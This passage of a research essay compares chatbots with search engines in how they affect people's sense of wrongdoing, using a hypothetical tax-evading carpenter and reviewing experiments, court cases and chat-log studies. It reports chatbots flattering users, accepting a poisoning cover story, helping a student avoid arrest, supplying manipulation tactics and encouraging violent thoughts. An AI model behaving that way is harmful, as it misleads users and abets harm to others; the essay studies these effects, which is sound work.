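With endorsement rates of 87% for the models and 39% for human advisers, and the 1.04-point effect from the live chat, Δ is about half a point on the seven-point scale. The chatbot would make people feel more in the right even if its tone and name had no effect. A chatbot that agreed with only 20% of users would have the opposite effect, with a Δ of about −0.2. These figures are only illustrative, since most real replies take no clear side and the endorsement rates come from requests for everyday advice.

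Nobody can do this calculation for a search engine, because none of these studies included one. A page of links doesn't usually contain a verdict on the person searching, although it may contain a forum thread in which strangers judge someone similar. When Ayad and Mitra had simulated users ask four models whether they, the users, had been in the wrong, none of the models ever refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit judgement about 65% of the time, and the other three more often offered insights without a verdict. A chatbot is therefore more likely than a search engine to take a side, for or against the user, but the size of any resulting difference is unknown.

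It is also uncertain how far the results apply to transgressive requests. Cheng and colleagues chose low-stakes conflicts in which reasonable people could support either side, and avoided clear-cut wrongs such as theft, partly so that participants' views could shift. Someone unsure whether they should have invited their brother to a party is easier to reassure than someone who knows they are about to break the law. Most of the other experiments used hypothetical dilemmas or the misdeeds of strangers.

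Timing may matter as well. The participants in the live chat had already acted, so a change of heart could lead to an apology at most. They may have wanted to hear that they had behaved well, which would make agreement easy to accept. The carpenter hasn't filed her return yet. If a chatbot made evasion seem less wrong to her now, it could affect what she does and how committed she becomes to it. But she can also still change her mind without hurting her self-image, so she might accept an objection more easily now than after signing the form.

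## One composed answer instead of a list of links

The carpenter has to read other people's pages to find what she wants through a search engine, though the engine itself doesn't comment on her plan. A search for "unreported cash income audit chance" might bring up the tax authority's notice on penalties, an accountant's story about a builder caught through his bank deposits, and a forum where strangers scold someone for asking the same thing. A chatbot could condense all three into a paragraph on how audits work, which would give her the facts, perhaps including the penalties, without the scolding.

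She might also miss posts encouraging tax evasion, since some people on forums have left cash income off their returns for years and recommend it. A composed answer could therefore leave her thinking better or worse of evasion than the links would have, depending on which links she would have opened.

### Fewer pages and fewer places to stop

*Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, an eye-tracking study, lists the steps of an ordinary web search as choosing keywords, inspecting the results, opening pages and comparing sources. It warns that a ready-made answer may cut short the comparing and checking. At each step of a search, the carpenter could also get bored, get scared or decide that $6,000 isn't worth the trouble.

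If she has a chance *s* of giving up at each of *k* steps, her chance of finishing is (1 − *s*)^*k*. When *s* is 5%, she finishes an eight-step search 66% of the time and a two-step chatbot exchange 90% of the time, although she thinks evasion equally wrong in both cases. If the chatbot also objects, and the objection makes her give up 30% of the time, her chance of finishing falls to 63%, slightly lower than with the search engine. These numbers are invented, but they show that one effective objection could make up for all the stopping points that the chatbot removes.

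People seem to visit fewer pages when they get a composed answer. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked 900 American adults through almost 70,000 Google searches. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and in 15% of those that didn't. They also ended the session more often after seeing a summary (26% against 16%). *Answering Without Referring* (Shi, Zhu and Gu, 2026) uses browsing records from more than 45,000 US households. In that study, 5.2% of ChatGPT sessions led to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Access Tied To 9% Drop In Traditional Search*.

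Neither study assigned people to an interface at random. Google may show summaries mostly for questions with short answers, and people often use ChatGPT for jobs like rewriting an email, which don't require visiting a website. People who end a search also may not have dropped their plan; the carpenter, for example, might close the browser because she has found what she needed.

A list of links doesn't guarantee that people read the pages they disagree with, either. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, Wang and Liu (2024) had 1,321 people each make three searches on debated topics such as homework and zoos. People's existing opinions affected how many results they clicked and how far down the page they went. Most of the change in their attitudes came with the first search, so an unwelcome page that the carpenter reaches only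 on her third search may have little effect.

### An objection that no list of links would make

A chatbot can respond to the carpenter's own plan. If she mentions that one of her cash jobs was for a landlord, it could point out that he will probably claim the repair as an expense, which leaves a record of the payment. It could also ask whether she would be happy for her competitors to do what she is planning. With a search engine, she could come across either point only if somebody had written a page that raised it and she opened that page.

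An objection may also be more persuasive in a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers instructed language models to persuade UK adults on political issues, either in a conversation or with a single message. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, or about three or four extra percentage points of agreement. Those models were instructed to persuade, whereas an ordinary assistant might not object at all. The study also didn't compare conversation with a page of search results.

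The quality of the advice probably isn't the obstacle. In a pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, MBA students and ethics experts considered language models' ethical advice as valuable as a human expert's.

### One-sided questions

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, ran an early experiment on how people look for information in the two interfaces. They assigned 115 Americans to use web search, a chatbot, or the same chatbot with references to its sources. Participants researched universal health care, student debt relief, or federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. For each topic, all three systems drew on the same 47 documents, split almost evenly between the two sides. Participants made at least three queries and wrote a short essay, then rated two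 new articles, one for their side and one against it.

The share of each person's queries that favoured their existing view exceeded the share that went against it by 1.5 percentage points for web search, 15.0 for the plain chatbot and 16.2 for the chatbot with references. Adding references made little difference. People made about three and a half queries each, so the chatbot figures amount to roughly half a query per session.

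In a second experiment, 148 new participants used a chatbot that the researchers had biased either towards or against the user's opinion. The table combines the two experiments and treats the neutral chatbots, with and without references, as one group.

| Measure | Web search (40 people) | Neutral chatbot (75) | Agreeing chatbot (73) | Opposing chatbot (75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries for the user's view, minus those against | 1.5% | 15.6% | 42.9% | 12.3% |
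| Shift towards the user's original view (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Essay sentences for the user's view, minus those against | 35.4% | 34.8% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Agreement with the article on the user's side, minus agreement with the other (five-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.84 | 2.44 | 1.51 |

People using a neutral chatbot asked more one-sided questions than people using web search, but their opinions didn't change and their essays were no more one-sided. Afterwards, though, they more strongly favoured the article that agreed with them.

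When the chatbot took the user's side, one-sided querying almost tripled. Opinions also moved by about a quarter of a point towards the user's original view, although the difference from the neutral chatbot was just short of significance (p = 0.053). The opposing chatbot barely changed what people asked. People noticed the opposing chatbot's bias but didn't rate the agreeing one as significantly more biased than the neutral one. The comparisons with the neutral chatbot are a little weaker because Sharma and colleagues reused the neutral group from the first experiment instead of recruiting it alongside the others.

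The gap in querying may exist partly because chat queries reveal more of the user's opinion. Someone who searches for "student loan forgiveness" could be on either side, and a researcher would presumably have to class the query as neutral. Chat users wrote longer and more opinionated questions, and one complained about greedy colleges before asking anything. Web searchers showed their leanings in their clicks, opening an average of 4.5 articles on their own side and 3.3 on the other. Chatting may therefore have exposed a bias that users already had.

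If the carpenter behaves like these participants, she might ask a chatbot, "Isn't it normal for small traders to keep a bit of cash back?" A balanced answer would probably not change her opinion. An agreeable one might lead her to ask more questions like that, and she might not notice that it was biased toward her view.

### Less effort and less ownership

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun argue in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) that people learn more deeply when they have to find and combine sources themselves. They tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 people. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of them. In the first, 1,104 participants imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. They read up on the subject with Google or ChatGPT, then wrote the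 friend advice.

People who had learned from a language model spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They put less thought into the advice they wrote and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter and less original, and it tended to be similar from person to person.

Two of the other experiments help separate the composed answer from the rest of the chat interface. In one, 1,979 people got the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. Each person could make only one query, so follow-up questions can't explain the difference. In the other, people prepared advice on a healthier lifestyle using either ordinary Google results or Google's AI Overview, so everyone used the same platform. The pattern also held when ChatGPT's answers included web links.

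Melumad and Yun also gave the advice to 1,501 independent readers without telling them how its writers had learned about the subject. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that readers found the advice from writers who had used a language model less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to adopt it. This doesn't show that those writers were less likely to follow their own advice.

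Still, the results count against the idea that chatting always makes people more committed. If the carpenter spent an evening piecing together a plan from a dozen websites, she might defend it against her friend's objections because of the work she had put in. She might feel little attachment to a plan that a chatbot gave her in twenty seconds, and drop it quickly.

But weak ownership could also make a bad plan easier to carry out, because she may feel less responsible for a plan that doesn't feel like hers. People also act on advice they had no part in forming, as the title of *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) suggests. And we can't infer much from a single answer about a long exchange, in which small early requests could make larger ones easier. Melumad and Yun's participants were mostly advising an imaginary friend about harmless things, for pay that didn't depend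 on how good the advice was, though Hedrih says the results held in later experiments on subjects that mattered to participants personally.

An earlier and much smaller experiment gave similar results on a question of risk. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, asked students to research whether certain sunscreens were safe and to advise someone about them. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025), 91 students took part and had 20 minutes for the research. Students who used ChatGPT reported less mental effort than those who used Google, and gave weaker arguments.

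### Newer trials on debated and risky topics

The available trials from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern public debates, political facts and health risks, rather than participants' own requests on moral or legal matters.

In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) assigned 194 people to research a claim such as "Bottled water should be banned" with either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. The participants listed arguments on both sides before and after the research.

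| Outcome | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed afterwards | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Quality of reasoning (0 to 4) | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| Kept the same attitude | 67.7% | 66.3% |
| Certainty about their opinion (1 to 5) | 4.36 | 4.37 |
| Time spent with the tool | 5 min 29 s | 7 min 59 s |

The two groups were almost identical except in the time they spent. The result for certainty matters because someone who is surer of an opinion should be harder to talk out of it. The chatbot users spent longer on the task, whereas Melumad and Yun's chatbot users spent less time learning. So a chatbot doesn't always save effort, and the stopping-point argument depends on how people use it.

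Yu and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a moderate effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. They also chose familiar debates. Most people already have a view on school uniforms and know the main arguments, so they have less to learn from either tool.

Larger trials on factual knowledge had similar results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had 2,858 people use a chatbot or a search engine to research political issues, including criminal justice and vaccines. Both groups' knowledge increased by almost exactly the same amount, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and the underlying paper, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google or no help on questions about US crime rates and vaccine safety.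 People learned about as much from ChatGPT as from Google and were about as confident in what they had learned. The carpenter would probably learn the penalties for evasion either way.

A chatbot that got the law wrong would leave the carpenter worse off. If it told her that she needn't declare small cash jobs and she believed it, leaving them out would no longer seem wrong to her. A page of links could contain the same mistake, but the correct rule might appear right below it. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found that people using search based on a language model made decisions about as accurately as people using traditional search when the model was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. In a second experiment, colour-coded highlighting helped people catch the model's errors.

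The trial with the best evidence of changed evaluations didn't involve a conversation. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone saw the same 12 results on their topic, four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. Some also saw an AI summary that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries added no information, so any effect had to come from selection and presentation.

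On a six-point scale that combined ratings from bad to good, harmful to beneficial and foolish to wise, the favourable summary raised attitudes by 0.38 of a point and the unfavourable one lowered them by 0.40. These effects are small, but they came from about 100 words on a page that also showed the other side. The unfavourable summary also lowered people's intention to consume the product by 0.35 of a point. The favourable one raised it by 0.15, which could have been chance. The two effects on intention didn't differ significantly, so they aren't evidence that warnings change behaviour more than reassurance does.

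Links to rival sources on the same page therefore don't cancel out a one-sided summary. However, participants couldn't click the links and hadn't chosen to search for the topic.

### From opinions to perceived wrongness

These trials measured what people asked, what they knew and thought, how deeply they reasoned, and how invested they felt in their advice. No participants rated how wrong their own requests were. The closest measure was the bad-to-good ratings in Xu and colleagues' trial, but someone who calls raw milk bad probably means that it might make them ill.

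The results make it plausible that a one-sided answer could change how the carpenter evaluates tax evasion, and that she would ask a chatbot more leading questions than she would type into a search box. They don't show that a balanced answer would make evasion seem less wrong to her than a page of links would. Opinions about school uniforms didn't differ, but that doesn't rule out such an effect, because nobody stood to save money by changing their mind about uniforms.

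The trials also provide little evidence about the scolding on the forum. Participants saw arguments and facts about public issues, and even those who read an opposing view weren't reading about something they planned to do. The carpenter could learn the same facts about penalties from a chatbot or a forum, but only the forum would show her people condemning someone for doing what she has in mind.

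## How successive turns can turn a question into a plan

In her first message, the carpenter might only ask how often the tax authority audits people in her trade. She then explains that two clients still owe her money and that she can't afford the full bill. Next she asks what her return would look like without the $6,000, and finally for a list of things to do, with dates, before the filing deadline. Each request goes only a little further than the last, but together they take her from curiosity to a plan for leaving the $6,000 off her return.

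Several things could have made her more committed during the conversation. Asking for something small may have made it easier to ask for something larger. When she gave her reasons, she put the case for evasion into her own words and gave the chatbot something to agree with. She may also want to act consistently with what she has said. The plan tells her what to do and when. Psychologists have studied small requests and concrete plans for decades, though nearly always with harmless behaviour.

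### A foot in the door

In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic experiments on the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who grant a small request become more likely to grant a larger one. They phoned housewives and asked them a few questions about the household products they used. Three days later they phoned again and asked to send a team to go through the cupboards for two hours. About 53% of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of women who received only the large request. In a second experiment, 17% of residents who had received no earlier request agreed to put a large "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn, compared with 76% of those who had been asked two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving.

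Later studies mostly found smaller effects. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled the first fifteen years of research, and nearly half of the studies had found no effect or the opposite one. Meta-analyses from that decade generally found correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 between the small request and later compliance. If half of all people comply, a correlation of 0.15 means that 57.5% comply after a small request and 42.5% comply without one. This 15-point gap is about half the size of the gap in the phone experiment.

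The usual explanation is that people work out their own attitudes partly by watching what they do. Someone who has answered a stranger's questions may decide that she is a helpful person. Similarly, the carpenter might notice that she has spent twenty minutes asking about unreported income and conclude that she is fairly comfortable with it. But she might just as well conclude that she is someone who checks the rules before acting, since a question about audits fits either interpretation.

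### Small requests in a chat

*AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance* (Adam, Wessel and Benlian, 2020) tested whether the technique works for a chatbot. Participants asked a bank's chatbot whether they could use their debit card in the US. Some then had to rate the conversation from one to five stars. Afterwards, the chatbot asked everyone to fill in a questionnaire taking five to seven minutes. The researchers also gave one version of the chatbot a name, small talk and sympathetic replies to make it seem more human.

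| Share who agreed to the questionnaire | No small request | Star rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 63% | 77% |
| Chatbot with human-like cues | 84% | 95% |

Adam and colleagues write that people who gave a star rating were more than twice as likely to agree, based on an odds ratio of 2.5 adjusted for age, gender and other differences. In percentages, agreement with the plain chatbot rose from 63% to 77%, or by about a fifth.

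Even that may be too generous, because the researchers removed 22 people who had declined to give a star rating. They did this to test the effect of having granted a small request. But people who won't click on a star probably won't fill in a questionnaire either, and such people stayed in the other groups. If the 153 remaining participants were split evenly among the four versions, and all 22 would have refused the questionnaire, agreement after a small request would have been about 67%, below the 74% without one. That is the worst case, but it shows that the exclusions alone could account for the whole effect.

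The star rating didn't work significantly better when people felt more social presence, though a sample of this size could easily miss such a difference. Adam and colleagues conclude that people wanted to seem consistent to themselves rather than to the chatbot. If so, the carpenter could feel bound by her earlier messages without feeling that anyone was there.

In 2024, Adam and Benlian compared interfaces more directly in *From web forms to chatbots*. They asked website visitors for information in either a conversational or a non-conversational style, in a field experiment with 386 people and an online experiment with 182. More people gave their email address when the request was conversational. The researchers attribute part of this to social presence and to changes in people's concerns about privacy.

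Both studies describe chatbots that predate today's assistants. The bank's chatbot ran on IBM's Watson and chose from prepared answers, so it could not have built a plan from what a user told it.

The effect doesn't require a conversation. In *Foot-in-the-door Mechanisms for Increasing Information Disclosure Online*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran two field experiments on sign-up forms, one with a financial technology company and one in a Facebook community for university alumni. People disclosed more when the questions went from least to most intrusive, and when the form spread them over several pages. So if small steps do make people bolder, the carpenter could also escalate through a series of searches, from "audit rates small business" to something she would be less happy for her friend to see.

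In all of these studies, the user gave researchers or a company something they wanted, whereas the carpenter wants something herself. Adam and colleagues point out that the wish to be consistent is strongest when people can't blame outside pressure for their first step, and nobody pressured her to ask about audits. But they also expect this wish to matter most when people care little about the request and a mistake would have minor consequences, which is true of giving a star rating but not of evading taxes.

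Chatbots do make some requests. If a chatbot ends its answer by offering to draw up a checklist, the carpenter only has to say "yes", which puts her in the same position as the people in these experiments. Accepting the offer also leaves her more deniability than proposing the checklist would, because the chatbot suggested it.

### A plan with times and places

Most people have good intentions that they never act on. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes a goal intention, such as "I intend to exercise more", from an implementation intention, which ties the act to a situation, such as "If it is Tuesday and I have finished work, then I will go to the pool." In an early experiment, Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter asked students to write a report, soon after Christmas Eve, about how they had spent it. Roughly 70% of those who had first decided when and where they would write the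 report sent it in on time, compared with about a third of the others.

In 2006, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of if-then plans and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations on reaching the goal, so the average person with such a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. A 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests found effects of between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. Plans worked better for people who were highly motivated to reach the goal.

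The evidence on if-then plans is much stronger than the evidence on small requests, but these plans mainly help people do what they already intend to do. They make people notice the right moment and act on it without further thought. A chatbot could therefore make the carpenter more likely to carry out her plan without changing how wrong she thinks it is or how much she wants to do it.

Let *i* be the share of people who still intend to go ahead after a conversation, and *g* the share of those who then follow through. The share who act is

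*A* = *i* × *g*.

Suppose half of the people who ask still intend to go ahead (*i*), and a third of those would follow through without a plan (*g*). Then about 17% of the people who ask act. If a plan raises *g* to 70%, as it did for the Christmas reports, 35% act. But if seeing the plan written out makes half of the would-be evaders change their minds, *i* falls to 25% and the share who act returns to about 17%.

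Second thoughts of this kind are plausible because a plan removes deniability. "Get my bill down" can mean many things, but a list entry for leaving out a particular client's payment has only one meaning. In delegation experiments by Köbis and colleagues, participants also cheated less when they had to spell out the cheating. The carpenter may become uncomfortable with the idea once she sees it on a list. People also feel less invested in advice that a language model has written for them, so she may not defend the plan very hard if her friend objects to it.

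How much a plan helps also depends on the act. If-then plans are useful to people who forget, put things off or miss their chance. The carpenter can leave $6,000 off her tax return simply by not typing a number. A schedule would matter more if she had several things to prepare before the deadline. The research mostly concerns goals like exercising and taking medication, which people are glad to have reached, so it offers little guidance here.

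### Three cases from court records

Chat records have begun to appear in criminal and civil cases, and some seem to show a question developing into a plan. Their legal status varies considerably.

| Case | Legal position | When the chat took place |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina wife | Civil suit against OpenAI, not yet tested in court; prosecutors dropped the criminal charges | During the alleged planning |
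| Florida man | Guilty plea to threats, stalking and unlawful use of a communication device; judge withheld a formal finding of guilt | While he was harassing his ex-girlfriend |
| Missouri student | Guilty plea to felony property damage; five years' probation | After the damage |

None of the three has produced a verdict after a trial.

The North Carolina case would be the clearest example of escalation if the allegations were true. In November 2026, a man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to kill him. According to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill*, he alleges that she first used the chatbot for work and household questions, then consulted it about her marriage, and later asked about a poisonous plant. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports the further allegation that the chatbot drew up a "personalized plan". Tom's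 Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* notes that the model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to the police.

Prosecutors charged the wife with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. The husband's own complaint also shows how hard such chats are to interpret. The wife reportedly told ChatGPT that she was asking about the plant to protect herself, because her husband might feed it to her. In screenshots filed with the complaint, the chatbot assures her in one answer that she is "asking it for exactly the right reason".

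She may have been planning a murder and given the chatbot a cover story, which it accepted, or she may have been frightened of her husband and asking for help, in which case she made no transgressive request. The messages fit both accounts. They also suggest how stating a reason could affect how wrong a request seems to the person making it. Someone who has described a question as self-protection, and has had that description confirmed, may find it easier to ask the next one.

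Another suit, over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, is at a similar stage. Martin (2026) reports in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* that a victim's widow alleges the chatbot advised the gunman.

In the Florida stalking case, a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT in March 2026 about the end of a six-month relationship, including his jealousy and his hopes of getting back together. His messages soon turned into threats to rape and kill his ex-girlfriend, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and deputies arrested him in May. He pleaded guilty on 13 August and received eight years of probation, according to court records cited in Colton's *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (2026).

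Some reports overstated the court's decision. CNN Chile's headline, *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia*, uses "condenan", which can mean "convict". But the judge withheld adjudication, which spared the man a felony conviction, and he was not charged with attempted murder.

In *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*, Berrien reports that a deputy who read two months of a man's messages to ChatGPT said they showed rehearsal and planning rather than "vague emotional outbursts". But the logs contained only the man's side of the conversation, so they show his messages getting worse but not whether the chatbot's replies contributed. The chatbot may have encouraged him, objected, or done both.

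There are also signs that the trouble began before the chats. His ex-girlfriend described him as erratic, jealous and controlling during the relationship, and she ended it by phone because she was afraid of his reaction. After the break-up, he threatened her directly as well as writing to ChatGPT. Some of what he told the chatbot may also have been false. He claimed to have bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none. A detailed plan in a chat log may therefore be partly fantasy, and readers can't tell how much from the log alone.

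In the Missouri case, the ChatGPT conversation could not have influenced the crime because it took place afterward. A student damaged 17 vehicles in a university parking lot after a party. About ten minutes after leaving, he opened ChatGPT and spent an hour asking about his chances of arrest, according to Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026). The police found the conversation when he handed over his phone, and he later pleaded guilty.

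The chat may have affected what he did next. ChatGPT first told him that smashing strangers' windscreens was serious and not just "party chaos". It then gave him advice about staying out of trouble, and when he mentioned that he was back home eating mozzarella sticks, it told him to enjoy them. An early objection may have little effect if everything after it is help. The student might have considered owning up that night, but he spent an hour discussing with ChatGPT how to avoid it. We can't know whether he would have owned up without the chat.

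### What the cases leave out

We can't tell from these cases whether a chatbot made any of these people more committed, because we have no comparison with similar people who didn't use one. Jealous men stalked their ex-girlfriends long before ChatGPT, and many still do without consulting it.

These cases also reached the courts because something had gone badly wrong. When a chatbot talks someone out of a crime, there is usually no victim, arrest or news coverage, so a collection of court cases would look much the same whether chatbots deterred many people or none.

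Some cases would appear even if chatbots had no influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users by late 2025. If one user in a million planned serious violence in a given year regardless of any software, and half of those mentioned it to the chatbot, there would be 400 alarming chat logs a year. These rates are made up, but with that many users, even very rare intentions will appear in the logs.

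The cases show that some people use a chatbot while planning, and that their messages can become more specific over weeks. That is a reason to study escalation, but it doesn't show that the dialogue caused it.

### Escalation in large sets of chat logs

Logs from ordinary users avoid part of this problem because nobody chose them for ending badly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues, a different team from the one that ran the echo-chamber experiments, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Using a tool that summarises conversations without showing researchers the raw text, they looked for signs that users might be handing over their beliefs, value judgements or decisions to Claude. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though the rates were higher for personal matters such as relationships.

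One pattern looks a lot like a plan that grows turn by turn. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest. Claude supplied the exact words, timing instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours" and "send at 18h", and in some cases tactics for manipulating the other person. Users seemed to send the messages almost unchanged, then came back for the next instruction. Each timing instruction ties an act to a moment, as Gollwitzer's if-then plans do. Because the user acts between turns, each new request builds on something already done, unlike in the carpenter's evening of questions.

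The logs also include users who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They regretted being inauthentic, which isn't the same as thinking they had done wrong. Still, their regret suggests that people can go along with a plan for many turns without quite adopting it as their own.

For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they could see what users did only if the users mentioned it in the same conversation. If the carpenter dropped her plan the next morning, her log would end with the plan, just as it would if she had carried it out.

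In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied far fewer people in much more detail. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 users and had a language model label them, for example as expressing delusional or violent thoughts. The model's labels agreed with the researchers' own about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. When users admitted to thinking about violence, the chatbot encouraged them about a third of the time.

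That figure is alarming, but it comes from an unusual group. All 19 users had come to the researchers' attention because of psychological harm from chatbots, and the team excluded logs without signs of delusion. Someone who believes a company is committing genocide may see violence against its staff as justified, whereas the carpenter knows she is doing something wrong and wants it to bother her less.

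Moore and colleagues also found that declarations of romantic interest, and claims by the chatbot to be sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. They caution that such messages could cause long conversations or result from them. The same uncertainty applies to transgressive plans, because people who aren't serious tend to leave early.

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about hiding income, and 20 of them firmly intend to do it while 80 are only curious. At each further turn, 90% of the determined users and half of the curious ones continue. After five of these turns, about 12 determined users and 2 or 3 curious ones remain. The share with a firm intention has risen from 20% to over 80%, although nobody has changed their mind. A researcher who compared early messages with late ones would see what looked like steep escalation.

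Following the same users from turn to turn removes this illusion, but they may still have intended to reach the plan all along. Someone who asks about audit rates first may just be testing how the chatbot reacts. Researchers with access to logs could learn more because chatbots don't always answer similar requests in the same way. If two users send nearly the same message, and one happens to get help while the other gets an objection, the difference in what they write next is better evidence of the chatbot's influence than the length of either conversation.

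## An experiment that would settle the question

Logs can show what the carpenter typed next but not how wrong she thought it was, so researchers would have to ask her. They would also have to decide which interface she used to find out whether the interface made a difference.

A limited search of the American Economic Association's registry, where economists announce experiments in advance, found no experiment that does both. Jiang and Ye (2026), in *AI Assistance, Social Preferences, and Beliefs in Economic Games*, plan to have people play money games alone and then with the option of asking an AI, but their entry doesn't mention a search engine. Hua (2026), in *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, is studying moral wiggle room in language models and asking people to rate how acceptable the choices are.

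The missing experiment would be large, but researchers have already used most of its parts separately.

### A tax return with a deadline

Researchers couldn't use the carpenter's real tax return, because no ethics committee would let them help people evade tax. The tax game from the delegation experiments, with $10 of earnings and the same 35% tax for the Red Cross, is a safer substitute. In this version, participants would file the declaration three days later, which gives them time to commit to a plan or abandon it.

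After earning the money, participants would say how much they intended to declare. Only those who planned to hide some of it would continue, because the others would have no dishonest request to make. This selection wouldn't bias the comparison, since the researchers would assign participants to an interface afterward.

The remaining participants would then look for ways to lower their bill. They could ask how the experimenters check declarations, what earlier players did or where the donations go. The answers would come from a small closed library about the game, much as Sharma and colleagues built their search engine and chatbots on one set of documents. The researchers would assign each person to one of three interfaces:

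- keyword search, which returns a ranked list of links to pages in the library
- a single composed answer to one question, with no further turns
- a chat, which starts with the same kind of answer and allows up to eight turns.

The same information would be available in all three interfaces, but people might not read the same parts of it. Someone using search might never open the page about the donations. That is one of the ways the interfaces differ, so the researchers shouldn't prevent it, but they should record which facts each person saw.

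### Separating the medium from the message

The closest existing design is in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which had 2,012 participants choose a free e-book. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search page ranked those books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, a difference that could have been due to chance. When the chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2% of people chose one.

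The instructions evidently mattered far more than the chat format. But Salvi and colleagues didn't test a search page that promoted the books just as hard, so they couldn't tell whether the persuasion depended on conversation.

The tax experiment would therefore use three versions of every interface. The neutral version would only state facts. The agreeing version would add that keeping a little back is understandable, and the challenging version would add that the Red Cross loses whatever people hide. In the search interface, these views would have to appear in comments by earlier players on the linked pages. These comments wouldn't be addressed to the reader, so the match between interfaces can't be perfect.

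That makes nine groups. A tenth group should read something unrelated, because people might take even a neutral reply as approval. Participants could also fill in the questionnaire from *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) to check whether they noticed the chatbot's stance. In a test of that questionnaire, people's ratings of more and less sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.3 standard deviations.

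The chatbot shouldn't be able to adapt to what the researchers know about a participant. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on disclosing persuasive intent, the chatbot's server never received information about which condition each participant was in. In the proposed experiment, the model would need its assigned stance, but the server should never receive participants' wrongness ratings.

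### What to measure

Participants would rate how wrong it is to ask for help hiding the income and, in a separate question, how wrong it is to hide it, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). They would answer before typing anything and again after using the interface. The first ratings would come before typing because putting the request into words might already change their judgement. Participants would also say how embarrassed they would be if the experimenter read their request and how likely they thought they were to be found out.

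Strangers would rate the same requests without knowing which interface each came from. Since keywords would reveal which requests came from the search engine, a language model could first restate every request as a standard sentence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) did this with conspiracy beliefs in *Just the Facts*, and only about one in twenty participants in their first experiment called the summary inaccurate. If people's wrongness ratings of their own requests fell while strangers' ratings stayed the same, the askers' judgement would have changed, not just their requests.

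The declaration itself would measure cheating. To measure commitment, the researchers would unexpectedly offer participants money to declare everything after all. Each person would name the smallest payment they would accept. The researchers would then draw a price at random and pay it if it was at least that high, so nobody would gain by exaggerating. They would do this for one participant in ten and let the others carry on with their plans.

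Commitment is then

*K* = *P* − *T*,

where *P* is the payment a person needs and *T* is the tax the plan would save. Hiding $4 saves $1.40. Someone who wants $2 to give up that plan has a *K* of $0.60. Someone who would settle for $1 has a *K* of −$0.40, and seems glad of an excuse to drop it.

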